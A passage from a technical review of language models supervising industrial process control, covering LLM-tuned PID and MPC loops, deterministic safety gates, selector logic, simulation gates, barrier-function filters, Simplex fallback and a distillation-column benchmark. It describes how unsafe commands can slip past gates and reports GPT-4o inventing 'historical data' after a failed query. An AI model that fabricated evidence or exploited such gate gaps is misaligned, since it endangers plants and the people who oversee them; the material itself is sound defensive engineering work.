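The solution is a minimum dwell time, the shortest time a controller must stay in force after a change. In this example, two steps are enough. In a more realistic loop, an error might first grow by a factor c after a change and then decay with a time constant T, so at time t after the change it never exceeds c · e^(−t/T) times its starting size. If each controller stays in force for longer than T · ln c, the error is smaller at the end of each period than at the start. For c = 3 and T = 2 minutes, the minimum dwell time is about 2.2 minutes.

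Du and Chan describe a supervising language model as part of this kind of switched system, in which consecutive changes are at least the model's response time apart. A slow language model therefore happens to provide some dwell time. It is better to have ordinary software enforce the wait, because a faster model would otherwise remove it. Setpoint changes don't alter the controller itself, so in a linear loop they need no dwell time for stability.

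*A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (Shou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) summarises a water-tank study by Wen and colleagues that compared direct control by a language model with supervision of a PID controller. The model failed to regulate the tank directly. As a supervisor that adjusted the gains, it improved the response under normal conditions but made irregular changes when the level measurement kept drifting. No choice of gains could have corrected for the drift, because a PID controller with integral action brings the false reading to the setpoint and leaves the real level wrong.

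### An operator, a language model and an MPC

Pershing, Stone and colleagues put a language model between an operator and a model predictive controller (MPC) in *LLM-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop MPC*. The team, from Brigham Young University and the drug company Takeda, had pharmaceutical production in mind. The paper uses HIL to mean human-in-the-loop, though control engineers often use it for hardware-in-the-loop, a test in which real control equipment runs against a simulated plant.

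The operator types a request in plain English. The language model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters running on a local graphics card, turns it into commands that change the settings of the model predictive controller (MPC). A script extracts the commands from the reply, asks the operator to approve them by typing "y" or "n", and sends the approved ones to the MPC. The MPC controls both heaters of a TCLab, the same kind of heater kit that Vyas and Mercangöz used.

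The language model could change most of the settings in the MPC problem. The published list includes the upper and lower limits on heater power, the largest step allowed, the penalties on heater use and on changes in heater power, the weight on temperature errors, the temperature band, and the time constant of the path the temperature should follow to its target. It doesn't include the plant model. The MPC didn't penalize temperatures inside the band, and it penalized those outside in proportion to the deviation, whereas the cost function above uses the squared deviation.

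Pershing and colleagues tested four requests:

| Request | Main change by the language model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make temperature 1 faster and temperature 2 slower | Approach time constant from 30 s to 5 s for temperature 1 and to 60 s for temperature 2 | Temperature 1 overshot by about 3 °C, temperature 2 by less |
| Prevent overshoot | Both time constants from 30 s to 60 s | No overshoot, slower rise |
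| Smooth out heater 2 | Penalty on heater movement from 0 to 10, then 20 | Smoother heater, nearly 400 s to approach 40 °C |
| Keep temperature 1 at 38–42 °C and heater 1 at 20–70% | Two limits on temperature and two on power | Heater stayed in range, temperature briefly exceeded 42 °C |

The request for limits matters most for safety. The operator asked for two ranges in the same sentence but got a hard limit on the heater and only a soft one on the temperature. The operator could not have foreseen this difference from the wording of the request. The heater's 20% minimum also made it harder to keep the temperature in range, because it stopped the MPC from switching heater 1 off while the temperature was too high.

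These tests show that a fairly small language model can translate sensible requests into sensible settings on real hardware. Pershing and colleagues report only one demonstration of each request and no error rate, so the tests don't show how often the language model gets a setting wrong. When asked to prevent overshoot, the language model also sent several commands that changed nothing. None of the four tests involved a drug process or concerned energy use, although the paper's conclusion mentions lower energy use as a result.

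Pershing and colleagues designed the system for operators who don't know how to tune an MPC, but an operator needs some of that knowledge to decide whether to approve a change such as dropping a time constant from 30 s to 5 s. A test of four requests on a heater kit is too limited to show whether human approval makes a plant safer.

### Writing and tuning a controller beforehand

Engineers can avoid most of these problems by using the language model only before the plant starts, to write control code or propose gains, and freezing the result once they have tested it. The model's randomness no longer matters after someone accepts a version. Du and Chan rank this use as having the strongest guarantees because classical verification methods apply to a finished controller regardless of who or what wrote it.

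*Agents4PLC* (2024), by Liu, Zeng and colleagues of Zhejiang University, was an early attempt to automate the whole sequence. Language-model agents planned and wrote a PLC program from a description in words. A compiler checked the syntax, then a formal verification tool checked whether the program satisfied specified properties in every state it could reach. If either check failed, a debugging agent suggested a repair and the coding agent tried again.

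With GPT-4o, the code generated by Liu and colleagues' system compiled for all 23 test tasks but met the functional requirements in only 8 of the 16 easy tasks and 2 of the 7 medium ones. The abstract's claim of a large advantage over previous methods is fair for the specialised system LLM4PLC, but ChatDev, a general-purpose programming system also running on GPT-4o, solved 7 easy tasks and 2 medium ones. Liu and colleagues also ran generated code for four tasks, including starting and stopping a motor and monitoring temperature and pressure, on a commercial control platform connected to a simulation.

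Current models would very likely score higher, but writing the properties would still be difficult. In one example, a light should be on when button 1 is pressed and button 2 is not, and the printed property requires exactly that. If this were the only property checked, a program that leaves the light on all the time would also pass. If the user supplies no properties, a language model in Agents4PLC can write them too, so the same misunderstanding could affect both the program and its test.

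*Benchmarking and Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Models for Feedback Controller Design* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six language models could design feedback controllers for 132 simulated systems, with up to six coupled or independent moving parts. Each model had three attempts at a controller and received the simulation results after each one. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 94.8% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 90.4% and GLM-5.2 in 82.3%. Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.5-397B each succeeded in between 50% and 58%.

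The success criteria were lenient, though. The output had to stay within 2% of its target during the last second of a five-second simulation, and it could overshoot by up to 100% before then. On the heated tank, a controller meant to raise the temperature by 5 °C could pass even if it briefly raised it by 10 °C. The simulations had no measurement noise, outside disturbances or actuator limits. Zhou and colleagues describe their criteria as a check of feasibility, not safety.

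The language models succeeded less often with PID controllers (63.0% on average) than with sliding-mode controllers (80.6%), which use the plant's equations to steer it onto a chosen path towards the target. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a language model can follow algebra for sliding-mode control but has to search for PID settings in only a few attempts. GPT-5.5 did almost equally well with both.

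Most failures came from overly cautious control. On the systems with four or more moving parts, only 0.2% of Qwen's controllers became unstable, while 68.3% stopped too far from the target. GPT-5.5 chose much larger gains, with a median proportional gain of 78 against Qwen's 8, and nearly always added a cap on the controller's output. Large gains work well in a simulator without noise, but on a real plant they also amplify measurement errors, so the models' ranking might change there.

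Zhou and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GPT-5.5's reasoning in 599 tuning exercises. On a robotic arm with one joint, its controllers reached the target in all three trials, while those of a version trained without most of that reasoning reached it in one of three. The test used real hardware, but the arm is much simpler than a chemical plant.

### Would a conventional optimiser do better?

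The argument for using a language model as a supervisor is that it can answer slowly and operators can state their goals in words. In *Large Language Models for Control*, every version of the GPT-4o controller ran the fan less when told to. However, the versions that used a predictive model tracked the temperature less well when the target fell, because the fan was the main means of cooling. Rewording the instruction had the same kind of effect as changing a weight in a model predictive controller, which also trades tracking accuracy for less fan use.

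The same paper argues that a language model can help when conditions change. Equipment ages, engineers replace sensors and managers set new objectives, and each change usually requires more modelling and tuning. A language model can read logs and updated procedures that never become variables in an MPC. However, it can also invent information. In one greenhouse run, a database query failed and GPT-4o cited "historical data" anyway. It set the heater to 75% and turned the fan on, although the greenhouse was 2.6 °C too cold.

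Once a goal is expressed in numbers, a conventional method may find better settings than a language model, and do so faster. Shou and colleagues asked language models to retune badly tuned PID controllers for 200 simulated processes with delays. The prompt described the current response. Software simulated each set of proposed gains and accepted it only if the output settled with less than 15% overshoot and less than 1% final error. Within eight attempts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus found acceptable gains for 75% to 89% of the processes.

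For comparison, Shou and colleagues used internal model control (IMC), a method that calculates the gains from the process constants by formula. Skogestad's tuning rule belongs to the same family. These are the IAEs in the four cases with detailed results:

| Simulated process | Original gains | IMC formula | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, long delay | 437.6 | 214.6 | 237.2 | 401.6 |
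| First-order, shorter delay | 185.5 | 92.7 | 99.4 | 102.4 |
| Second-order, long delay | 625.9 | 176.1 | 199.4 | 260.2 |
| Second-order, shorter delay | 33.1 | 16.2 | 29.9 | 23.7 |

The formula gave a lower IAE in every case. DeepSeek's IAE was 7% to 85% higher than the formula's, and Qwen's was 10% to 87% higher. The comparison favours the formula, which had the exact process constants, while the language models had to work from the response, the delay and ten worked examples. On a real plant, someone would have to estimate the constants first, but engineers can often do that with a simple step test. The language models also relied on the IMC formula, which was used to produce the worked examples in their prompts.

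A much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, did better than both large ones after training for this task. Its first proposal was acceptable for 94.0% of the processes, compared with 71.0% for Qwen3.7-Plus and 56.5% for DeepSeek. The main part of that training used 40,000 examples with gains from the IMC formula as the right answers. If the process constants are known, a plant can compute the formula directly in microseconds, so there seems to be little reason to run a language model that imitates it.

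MPC is harder to beat than a tuning formula because it handles several variables and limits at once. The distillation benchmark *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control* compares a language model directly with MPC.

In *An LLM-Driven Workflow for Automated Process Control Strategy Generation and Tuning*, Luna Rueda and Hellgardt (2026) have a language model write the code that assigns an actuator to control each measurement, builds the controllers and simulates them. Bayesian optimisation, a numerical search method designed to need few trials, then chooses the gains. This is more sensible than having the language model choose them, but Luna Rueda and Hellgardt haven't compared the result with an engineer's design, so its quality is unknown.

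## How can a deterministic layer limit what the model does?

The simplest gates in a deterministic layer compare a command with a few stored numbers. More elaborate ones predict how the plant would respond, or keep a trusted controller ready to take over.

### Lists, ranges and speed limits

The most basic gate checks each command against a list of variables the model may change. On the heated tank, the list might contain only the temperature setpoint, so the gate would block any command to change the PID gains or the trip point. This works only if the model can't edit the list and has no other route to the plant. A prompt instruction to leave the trip point alone is not a gate, because the model may fail to follow it.

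The contents of the list depend on how much authority the plant's owners give the model. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing language models' recommendations offline, describes three levels of authority. An advisory model may explain, recommend checks and suggest that a person take over. A supervised model may also propose limited corrections for a person to approve, and a constrained autonomous model may propose actions within a fixed format and operating range. Poor sensor data can lower a model's authority during an episode, but the model can't raise it by arguing that the situation requires more.

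A range limit bounds the value itself. If s is the proposed setpoint and the tank may run between 75 and 85 °C, the simplest version is

s_new = min(max(s, 75), 85)

This formula clips: it moves any value outside the range to the nearest limit. Clipping handles nonsensical values poorly. If the model writes 825 instead of 82.5, clipping sets the tank to 85 °C, the hottest value allowed. It's usually safer to reject such a proposal and keep the last setpoint. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026), a study in which a language model sets seven actuators in an emulated ventilation system, relies on clipping but states that clipping does not guarantee comfort, ventilation or stability.

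A step limit restricts how far the setpoint can move at once. With at most 0.5 °C every five minutes, the rule is

s_k = s_(k−1) + min(max(s − s_(k−1), −0.5), 0.5)

where s_(k−1) is the setpoint now in force. Crossing the whole range from 75 to 85 °C then takes 20 steps, or 100 minutes. The limit has to apply per five minutes and not per proposal, because a model that answered every ten seconds could otherwise cross the range in 200 seconds.

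A cumulative limit restricts the total movement over a longer period:

Σ |Δs| over the last 60 minutes ≤ 2 °C

At 2 °C an hour, the same crossing takes five hours. The sum should cover the last 60 minutes, not the current clock hour. Otherwise the model could use one hour's allowance between 12:40 and 13:00 and the next hour's between 13:00 and 13:20, changing the tank's temperature by 4 °C in 40 minutes.

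The table applies these gates to the tank at a setpoint of 80 °C.

| Proposal | Gate that acts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the trip point from 95 to 100 °C | Permitted variables | Blocked |
| Setpoint of 825 °C | Range, with rejection | Stays at 80 °C |
| Setpoint of 84 °C, no changes in the last hour | Step | 80.5 °C |
| Setpoint of 84 °C, after 1.8 °C of changes in the last hour | Cumulative | 80.2 °C |
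| Setpoint of 80.5 °C when 79 °C is right | None | 80.5 °C |

Strict rate limits give alarms time to go off and people time to notice a bad trend, but they also delay good corrections. If a new feed makes 76 °C the right temperature, the hourly limit keeps the tank too hot for more than an hour. Engineers can allow faster moves in the safe direction, say 2 °C every five minutes downwards, but some processes have no safe direction, such as those where the liquid solidifies when it cools.

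### Checking proposals against the plant drawings

Limits on numbers don't help when the model names the wrong equipment. Every valve, pump and sensor in a plant has a label, called a tag, and a piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID) shows how the equipment connects. Software can store this diagram as a graph, with equipment as the nodes and pipes as the links, and check each of the model's proposals against it.

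Schall (2026), in *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, built a four-layer system around this check. The language model works only in a monitoring layer. Conventional software gathers sensor readings, diagrams and operating procedures into a document, and the model reads it and makes a proposal. Deterministic programs then decide whether the proposal goes ahead and carry it out. They make four checks against the diagram:

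- **Existence:** a command to close valve V-109 fails if the plant has no V-109.
- **Actuatability:** the tag must belong to something that software can move, which rules out sensors and hand-operated valves.
- **Fail state:** the command must be consistent with the position that the equipment takes when it loses power or air.
- **Downstream impact:** the program follows the pipes to find out what else the action would affect. Closing the tank's outlet, for instance, would starve the reactor behind it.

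A further list names the actions that are forbidden in each scenario.

Schall tested the system on five synthetic scenarios. Three came from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a benchmark since 1993, and the other two involved a polymer reactor and a dryer. He first wrote 43 proposals to test the checks, which caught every faulty one. He then ran the language model 50 times, and it made unsafe proposals in 10% to 70% of the runs, depending on the scenario. The checks caught every invalid proposal of the types they covered.

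Schall calls the first result "100% recall" on the covered failure modes. Recall is the share of faulty proposals that a gate catches:

recall = faulty proposals caught / all faulty proposals

The result shows that the code worked as intended on these cases, which is worth testing because a bug in a gate can be dangerous. But a program that checks tags against a complete list should catch every tag that isn't on it, so the 100% is closer to a passed software test than to a measurement of how safe the plant would be.

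The "covered failure modes" exclude many possible errors. For example, a command to open the right valve much too far could pass, because the valve exists, software can move it and nobody has forbidden it. Recall also doesn't count false alarms, so a gate that blocked every proposal would score 100%. The 43 cases are also too few to rule out rare misses. If all 43 had been faulty and drawn at random from the errors of a real plant, the result would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 6.7% at 95% confidence. Schall wrote the cases himself, so even that bound doesn't apply to a real plant.

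The 10% to 70% range is more informative because it indicates how many unsafe proposals the gate would have to catch. At one proposal every five minutes, a model that is unsafe 70% of the time makes about 200 unsafe proposals a day, and a gate that missed 1% of them would let through about two. The range is imprecise, though. If Schall divided the 50 runs equally among the scenarios, the 70% comes from ten runs, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

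### MIN and MAX selectors

The right limit for an actuator often changes with conditions. A heater power of 58% may be fine on one day and too much on another, when the feed is warmer. Instead of storing a fixed number, engineers can have a second controller calculate the limit from live measurements and use a selector to choose between the two commands:

u = min(u_model, u_85)

Here u_model is the heater power that the language model outputs, and u_85 is the output of a PI controller with a tank temperature setpoint of 85 °C. If the language model outputs 70% and the PI controller outputs 55%, the heater gets 55%. This method doesn't require a plant model.

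Engineers have used selectors for more than 60 years. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) gives the rules for arranging them. A limit needs a MIN selector if a small command satisfies it, as with the heater, and a MAX selector if a large command does. If two limits can conflict, the selector for the more important one goes last, closest to the actuator. The first selector should receive a normal value for the actuator, so that the command is well defined when no limit is active.

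Skogestad's example is a barn with 80 cows and one fan, which normally runs at 50%. Carbon dioxide (CO₂) should stay below 1,000 parts per million (ppm), and the temperature should stay between 5 and 20 °C. Three controllers each calculate a fan speed for one of these limits, and air quality has priority over warmth:

fan = max( min(50, u_cold), u_hot, u_CO₂ )

On a day when it is −10 °C outside, both goals can't be met. By the equations of Skogestad's barn model, the order of the selectors has these effects if there is no heater:

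| Selector closest to the fan | Fan speed | CO₂ | Temperature in the barn |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX, which protects air quality | 46% | 1,000 ppm | −2 °C |
| MIN, which protects against cold | 18% | About 1,870 ppm | 5 °C |

The conflict is always resolved the same way, because the rule is fixed in the wiring. Selectors still need careful design. A controller that isn't selected must stop accumulating error in its integral term, or it will issue a badly wrong command when it takes over. Noisy measurements can make the selector switch rapidly between controllers. Skogestad also warns that selectors can make some problems look impossible even though a controller handling several actuators at once could solve them.

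In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) replaced the controllers in such a network with language models. Each control loop had its own agent, which received only its measurement, its setpoint, its priority and the kind of selector it fed into. The agents ran on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is small enough for a consumer graphics card, and made a decision every five minutes. In one version, fixed selectors combined the agents' commands. In another, a larger model, Claude, acted as the orchestrator at a slower pace.

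Nogueira and Skogestad tested the system on the ventilation of a dairy barn over four days of mixed-season weather. They report that it produced auditable trajectories, with a reason for each decision in an operator's language. Such a log would help an engineer investigate a problem, but it doesn't guarantee that the decisions were correct.

The paper also states that the selectors resolve every conflict deterministically, whatever the language models produce. This is true of the fixed selectors, but it can hold for a Claude orchestrator only if fixed selectors below it still make the final choice. Even a deterministic selector can pass on an unsafe command, because it can only pick from the commands it receives. Suppose that on the −10 °C day the CO₂ agent misreads its sensor and outputs 10% instead of 46%. The formula then passes on the cold agent's 18%, and CO₂ rises to about 1,870 ppm.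 If the agent that guards against heat wrongly outputs 100%, the MAX selector passes that on, and the barn cools to about −6 °C. A conventional PI controller for each critical limit, wired into the last selector alongside the agents, would prevent the CO₂ error but not the unnecessary 100%.

### Trying the action on a simulator first

A selector responds to a limit when the measurement gets close to it. A simulation gate looks further ahead. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* describes one for a distillation column, where a language model proposes purity setpoints every five minutes:

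1. The software copies the current state of the column into a simulator.
2. It applies the proposed setpoints and runs the simulation 30 minutes ahead, with the regulatory layer working as usual.
3. It calculates the margin to each of nine limits, on purities, liquid inventories, flows and actuators, throughout the 30 minutes.
4. If every margin stays positive, the proposal goes to the plant. Otherwise the software keeps the last setpoints it accepted, and records which limit failed and by how much.

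As a formula, with m_i(t) as the margin to limit i at time t, the gate admits a proposal if

m_i(t) ≥ −10⁻⁶ for every limit i and every t from 0 to 30 minutes

The tiny tolerance is needed because the column's purity target lay exactly on one of the limits, so rounding errors of about 10⁻⁸ made a normal column look unsafe before the simulation began. If the simulation fails to finish, the gate blocks the proposal.

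This gate cannot detect harm that starts more than 30 minutes ahead, because its simulation ends there. Suppose a proposal makes the level in the heated tank fall from 60% by one percentage point a minute, and the level must not drop below 20%. The simulation ends with the level at 30%, so the gate admits the proposal. It admits the same proposal again after five and ten minutes. After 15 minutes, the simulated level crosses the limit, and the gate reverts to the last accepted setpoints, which are the ones that caused the fall. The distillation benchmark documents the same kind of late detection.

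The gate also assumes that the feed won't change during the 30 minutes. The column was itself a simulation, so the software could exactly copy all 82 numbers that describe its state. On a real column, engineers measure only some of these and have to estimate the rest. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, likewise tested a simulation gate with a simulator that matched the simulated plant. Neither experiment shows how well such a gate works when its simulator is wrong.

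Engineers can first run the checks that need less computation, then simulate only the proposals that pass. *From Detection to Action* (2026) takes a similar approach, combining checks against interlocks, operating limits and the plant's dynamics with a safe fallback if no plan passes. Engineers should not average the checks into a score, because an excellent result on one would then make up for a failure on another. Misra and colleagues' framework excludes any proposal that fails even one hard check, such as those for valid evidence, sufficient authority or acceptable physical consequences. It also fixes the length of the simulation in advance, so that a model can't set a shorter one that ends before the damage appears.

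### The smallest safe correction

A simulation gate accepts or blocks a whole proposal. A control barrier function (CBF) filter makes the smallest change that keeps the command safe. Engineers first choose a function h that is positive while the plant is safe and zero at the limit. For a maximum of 85 °C, h can simply be 85 minus the tank's temperature. At every moment, the filter then solves

minimise (u − u_model)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α · h

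The condition lets the plant approach the limit, but only more and more slowly as the margin h shrinks. At the limit, h is zero and may not fall further. A larger α lets the plant slow down later and more sharply.

For the tank, let y be the temperature above 80 °C and u the heater power above 50%. With K = 1 °C per percentage point and a time constant τ of two minutes, the tank follows dy/dt = (u − y)/τ, and h = 5 − y. Inserting these into the condition gives

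u ≤ y + α · τ · (5 − y)

With α = 1 per minute, this becomes u ≤ 10 − y, so the filter is

u = min(u_model, 10 − y)

The heater may run at up to 60% at 80 °C, 56% at 84 °C, and 55% at 85 °C, where 55% is the power that holds the tank at 85 °C. If the model's output is 58%, the heater runs at 58% when the tank is at 80 °C and at 56% when it is at 84 °C. A fixed cap at 55% would also keep the tank below 85 °C, but it would heat a cold tank more slowly. A fixed cap at 60% would let the temperature climb to 90 °C.

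The filter has to run continuously, not just when the model issues a command. If it approved a heater setting of 60% at 80 °C and that setting then held for five minutes, the tank would reach 89 °C. The filter therefore belongs in the PLC or DCS that controls the heater, where it can correct a command many times before the language model issues another.

The filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the plant equation. Suppose that warmer feed adds the equivalent of four points of heater power and the filter doesn't account for it. If the model keeps commanding too much power, the tank settles at 87 °C. Engineers can subtract the largest expected disturbance from the limit, which gives u ≤ 6 − y and restores the maximum of 85 °C, but the tank then can't get above 83 °C when the disturbance is absent. The filter also works only if a safe command exists. The tank's heater can always be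 turned down, but the available cooling may be too weak to stop a reactor that is close to runaway, so engineers have to set the limit well before that point.

### Handing over to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture doesn't correct the model's commands. It takes control away from the model when necessary. An untrusted controller, here the language model, runs the plant as long as a simple trusted controller could still rescue it. A decision module checks this at fixed intervals:

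u = u_model if the plant will still be recoverable at the next check, otherwise u = u_trusted

A state is "recoverable" if the trusted controller can keep the plant within its safety limits from that state onwards. Engineers have to identify these states beforehand and prove that the trusted controller can keep the plant safe from each of them, but they don't have to prove anything about the language model. Misra and colleagues describe a variant called Black-Box Simplex, which extends the idea to controllers whose internal workings are unavailable.

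Suppose the tank must never exceed 95 °C and the trusted controller just switches the heater off. Heat stored in the heating element can then warm the tank by another 3 °C, so the heater has to be off by 92 °C. In the worst case, the language model applies full power immediately after a check. The decision module therefore has to take over at 90.4 °C with checks every five seconds, or at 81.2 °C with checks every 30 seconds. The longer interval leaves the model almost no room above the normal 80 °C.

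Simple limits are worth using alongside advanced ones because they can leave the decision module with much less to do. If the PLC caps the heater at 60%, the tank can't get above 90 °C in normal conditions, so even a slow module rarely needs to act.

Unlike a shutdown, Simplex can hand control back once the plant has recovered. Like any other switched controller, it needs a minimum dwell time before each change. Choosing a safe fallback is harder. Switching off the heater is safe for a tank of warm water but not for a liquid that sets solid in the pipes. Keeping the last accepted setpoint, as the distillation gate does, is safe only while conditions resemble those in which the software accepted it. The benchmark places its gate in the Simplex tradition, but the gate lacks the Simplex guarantee because an old setpoint is not a controller proved safe from every recoverable state.

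### What can still get past a gate

Most of these gates depend on measurements, and a wrong measurement affects the check as much as the model. If the tank's sensor reads 3 °C too low, the barrier filter above lets the tank settle at 86.5 °C while the display shows 83.5 °C. A simulation gate starts from the wrong temperature, so its prediction is wrong too. A separate sensor for the gate helps, as it does for a safety instrumented system. Range and step limits on the setpoint still work with a broken sensor because they don't use one, although the PID loop below them will then hold the wrong temperature.

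Proposals that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. Cumulative limits deal with slow drift, but harmful combinations of variables are harder to foresee. Suppose that a language model sets the tank's heater and feed flow directly, that the feed arrives at 30 °C, and that 50% power at full flow warms it to 80 °C. One rule allows up to 60% power, which gives 90 °C at full flow. Another allows the flow to fall to 80%, which gives 92.5 °C at 50% power. Either change alone stays below the limit of 95 °C, but together they heat the tank to 105 °C. The gate therefore also needs a rule that limits the ratio of power to flow. If two language models each controlled one variable, neither would necessarily detect the combination.

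A gate can also block every bad action while the plant gets worse, because it doesn't make the model choose good ones. In *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026), a language-model system with a separate safeguard executed no physically invalid actions but prevented only five threshold breaches, a third of the total. Two conventional neural networks prevented 26.7% and 13.3%. If the total was 15, as the percentages imply, the language-model system prevented one more breach than the better network.

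Stricter rules can make this problem worse. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that a validator may reject a helpful action because its conditions are too narrow. A rejection does little harm in normal operation, since the plant carries on at its last setpoint, but during a fault, keeping that setpoint may be the most dangerous choice. If the tank's cooling has failed and the model proposes cutting the setpoint by 3 °C, a limit of 0.5 °C every five minutes delays the full cut by about half an hour.

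## What did a four-way test on a distillation column find?

The 30-minute simulation gate described above comes from *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, a July 2026 preprint by Rosenthal. Rosenthal ran the same simulated distillation column four ways, two with a language model and two without. The test compared the language model with a tuned MPC and included ten language-model runs for each set of conditions. It therefore gives a better idea of which supervisory tasks suit a language model than most earlier experiments, which used a weak conventional controller for comparison or had too few repeat runs.

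### Two purities that move together

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. Liquid boils at the bottom, the vapour rises, and a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid. Some of this liquid leaves as the top product. The rest, called reflux, runs back down the column and washes the heavier component out of the rising vapour. The light component, which boils more easily, collects at the top.

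Rosenthal used "Column A", a distillation column model that control researchers have studied since the 1980s. *MATLAB Distillation column model ("Column A")* (Skogestad, 1996) describes a column with 40 theoretical stages that receives an equal mixture of two liquids. In normal operation, the light component makes up 99% of the top product and 1% of the bottom product, and these two figures are the specification. To meet it, a controller can adjust two flows, the reflux and the boilup (the vapour that the heater at the bottom produces).

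Reflux and boilup each affect the purity of both products. In *Dynamics and Control of Distillation Columns*, Skogestad (1997) raised the reflux by 0.1% and left the boilup unchanged. The light component rose from 99% to about 99.2% of the top product and from 1% to about 1.35% of the bottom product, so the top product became purer and the bottom product less pure. The extra reflux is liquid that no longer leaves at the top, so more of the light component has to leave at the bottom.

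For small changes in reflux (ΔL) and boilup (ΔV), Skogestad gives these final effects:

Δy_D = 0.8754 · ΔL − 0.8618 · ΔV

Δx_B = 1.0846 · ΔL − 1.0982 · ΔV

Here y_D is the fraction of light component in the top product and x_B the fraction in the bottom product. To change y_D while holding x_B constant, a controller must raise the boilup by 0.9876 for every unit of added reflux. Each unit of reflux then raises y_D by only 0.024, compared with 0.8754 when the boilup is fixed, a ratio of about 36. Skogestad regards a ratio above about 10 as a sign of serious control problems. Fast control avoids part of the coupling because a change in reflux takes about two and a half minutes to reach the bottom, but a supervisor that acts every five minutes is too slow to use this delay.

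The column also settles slowly, with a dominant time constant of 194 minutes, about three times the length of Rosenthal's 60-minute runs. Feedback can shorten the response to less than ten minutes, but if the controller lets the column drift, the drift may still be getting worse when the run ends.

### Four configurations and two tasks

The language model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose weights anyone can download. It chose setpoints for the two purities, and an MPC with a linear model of the column adjusted the flows.

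| Configuration | Purity setpoints | Controller below | Check on setpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID alone | Fixed at the specification | PID | None |
| MPC alone | Fixed at the specification | Linear MPC | None |
| Language model, ungated | New choice every five minutes | Linear MPC | None |
| Language model, gated | New choice every five minutes | Linear MPC | 30-minute simulation against nine limits |

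Each run lasted 60 simulated minutes, which gave the language model twelve decisions. In four of the five scenarios, either the feed flow rose or fell by 20% or the share of light component in the feed rose or fell by 10%, five minutes into the run. The fifth scenario had no disturbance.

Rosenthal compared the MPC with the ungated language model at 16 operating points away from normal, with feed flows from 80% to 120% of the usual rate and feeds containing 45% to 55% light component. Each controller had two tasks at each point. In disturbance rejection, the column started on specification and the controller had to keep it there. In target acquisition, the column started with the reflux and boilup for normal operation, which were wrong for the feed it was receiving, and the controller had to bring both products to specification. The language model did each task ten times in each of five scenarios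 at every point, for a total of 1,600 runs.

The score was the integral absolute error (IAE), measured from the specification regardless of the setpoint the language model chose. Its unit is mole fraction times minutes, so if the errors in the two products add up to one percentage point for an hour, the IAE is 0.6.

### Better at reaching a target than at holding it

The table gives the 95th-percentile IAE, the value that only the worst 5% of results exceed.

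| Task | MPC alone | Language model over MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Target acquisition | 162.08 | 58.55 |
| Disturbance rejection | 0.38 | 3.90 |

The language model reduced the error by a factor of 2.77 in target acquisition but made it about ten times as large in disturbance rejection. Excluding the low-feed points, where the column is hardest to control, barely changed either ratio. The published figures are not quite comparable. Judging by Rosenthal's ratios, 58.55 is at the upper end of the language model's confidence interval, while 3.90 is close to the central estimate. At the upper end of the interval for disturbance rejection, the language model's error would be 16 times the MPC's.

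Both controllers scored poorly on target acquisition. A single 60-minute run can't have an IAE above about 119, because neither fraction can be wrong by more than 0.99, so the MPC's 162.08 must combine several runs. If it is the sum over the five scenarios, the errors in the two products added up to an average of 54 percentage points with the MPC and 20 with the language model. The column would not have been making saleable products under either controller in these bad cases.

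Rosenthal attributes the language model's advantage to its ability to plan a route in several steps, whereas the MPC's linear model becomes inaccurate far from the specification. This is plausible, because a linear model has to predict over a shorter range for each of several nearby setpoints than for one distant setpoint. But a few lines of conventional code can also move a setpoint gradually, and none of the four configurations did this. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of the language model's planning from the benefit of moving the setpoint gradually.

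The MPC could also have been stronger. Rosenthal acknowledges that the comparison includes no MPC with a nonlinear model and none that switches settings with the operating point. A simpler improvement is to have a linear controller work with logarithmic purities:

X = ln( x / (1 − x) )

For the top product, 98%, 99% and 99.5% become 3.89, 4.60 and 5.29. Doubling and halving the impurity are then equally large steps, which is closer to how the column responds. In Skogestad's simulations, reflux changes ranging from 0.1% to 50% had almost the same effect per unit of reflux on this scale for the first ten minutes. In 1997, he complained that studies of nonlinear control on distillation columns almost never compared their results with linear controllers that use this scale. That comparison would be worth making here before crediting the language model with handling nonlinearity.

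Failed runs are a further problem. By Rosenthal's count, about 416 of DeepSeek's 800 target-acquisition runs failed. If these runs have no IAE, like a run in the gate test that ended at its first decision, then the IAE of 58.55 covers only the runs DeepSeek completed. An engineer choosing between the two controllers would want to know how the MPC did in the conditions where DeepSeek failed.

### PID alone beat a language model over PID

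The disturbance-rejection result has fewer complications. Rosenthal also tested disturbance rejection at the normal operating point and added another variant, in which the language model chose setpoints for the PID controllers directly. A plant might want this arrangement to save the cost of licensing, commissioning and maintaining an MPC. The table gives the IAE for each disturbance, using the median of ten runs for the language model.

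| Disturbance | PID alone | MPC alone | Language model over MPC | Language model over PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed flow +20% | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.133 | 1.020 |
| Feed flow −20% | 0.304 | 0.021 | 0.198 | 0.549 |
| Light component in feed +10% | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.139 |
| Light component in feed −10% | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.147 |

All 50 runs with the language model adjusting the PID setpoints finished without a crash, but on every disturbance the control error was 1.8 to 8.2 times as large as with PID alone. The extra error came entirely from the model's decisions to move the setpoints. If it had left them at the specification for the whole hour, it would have matched PID alone.

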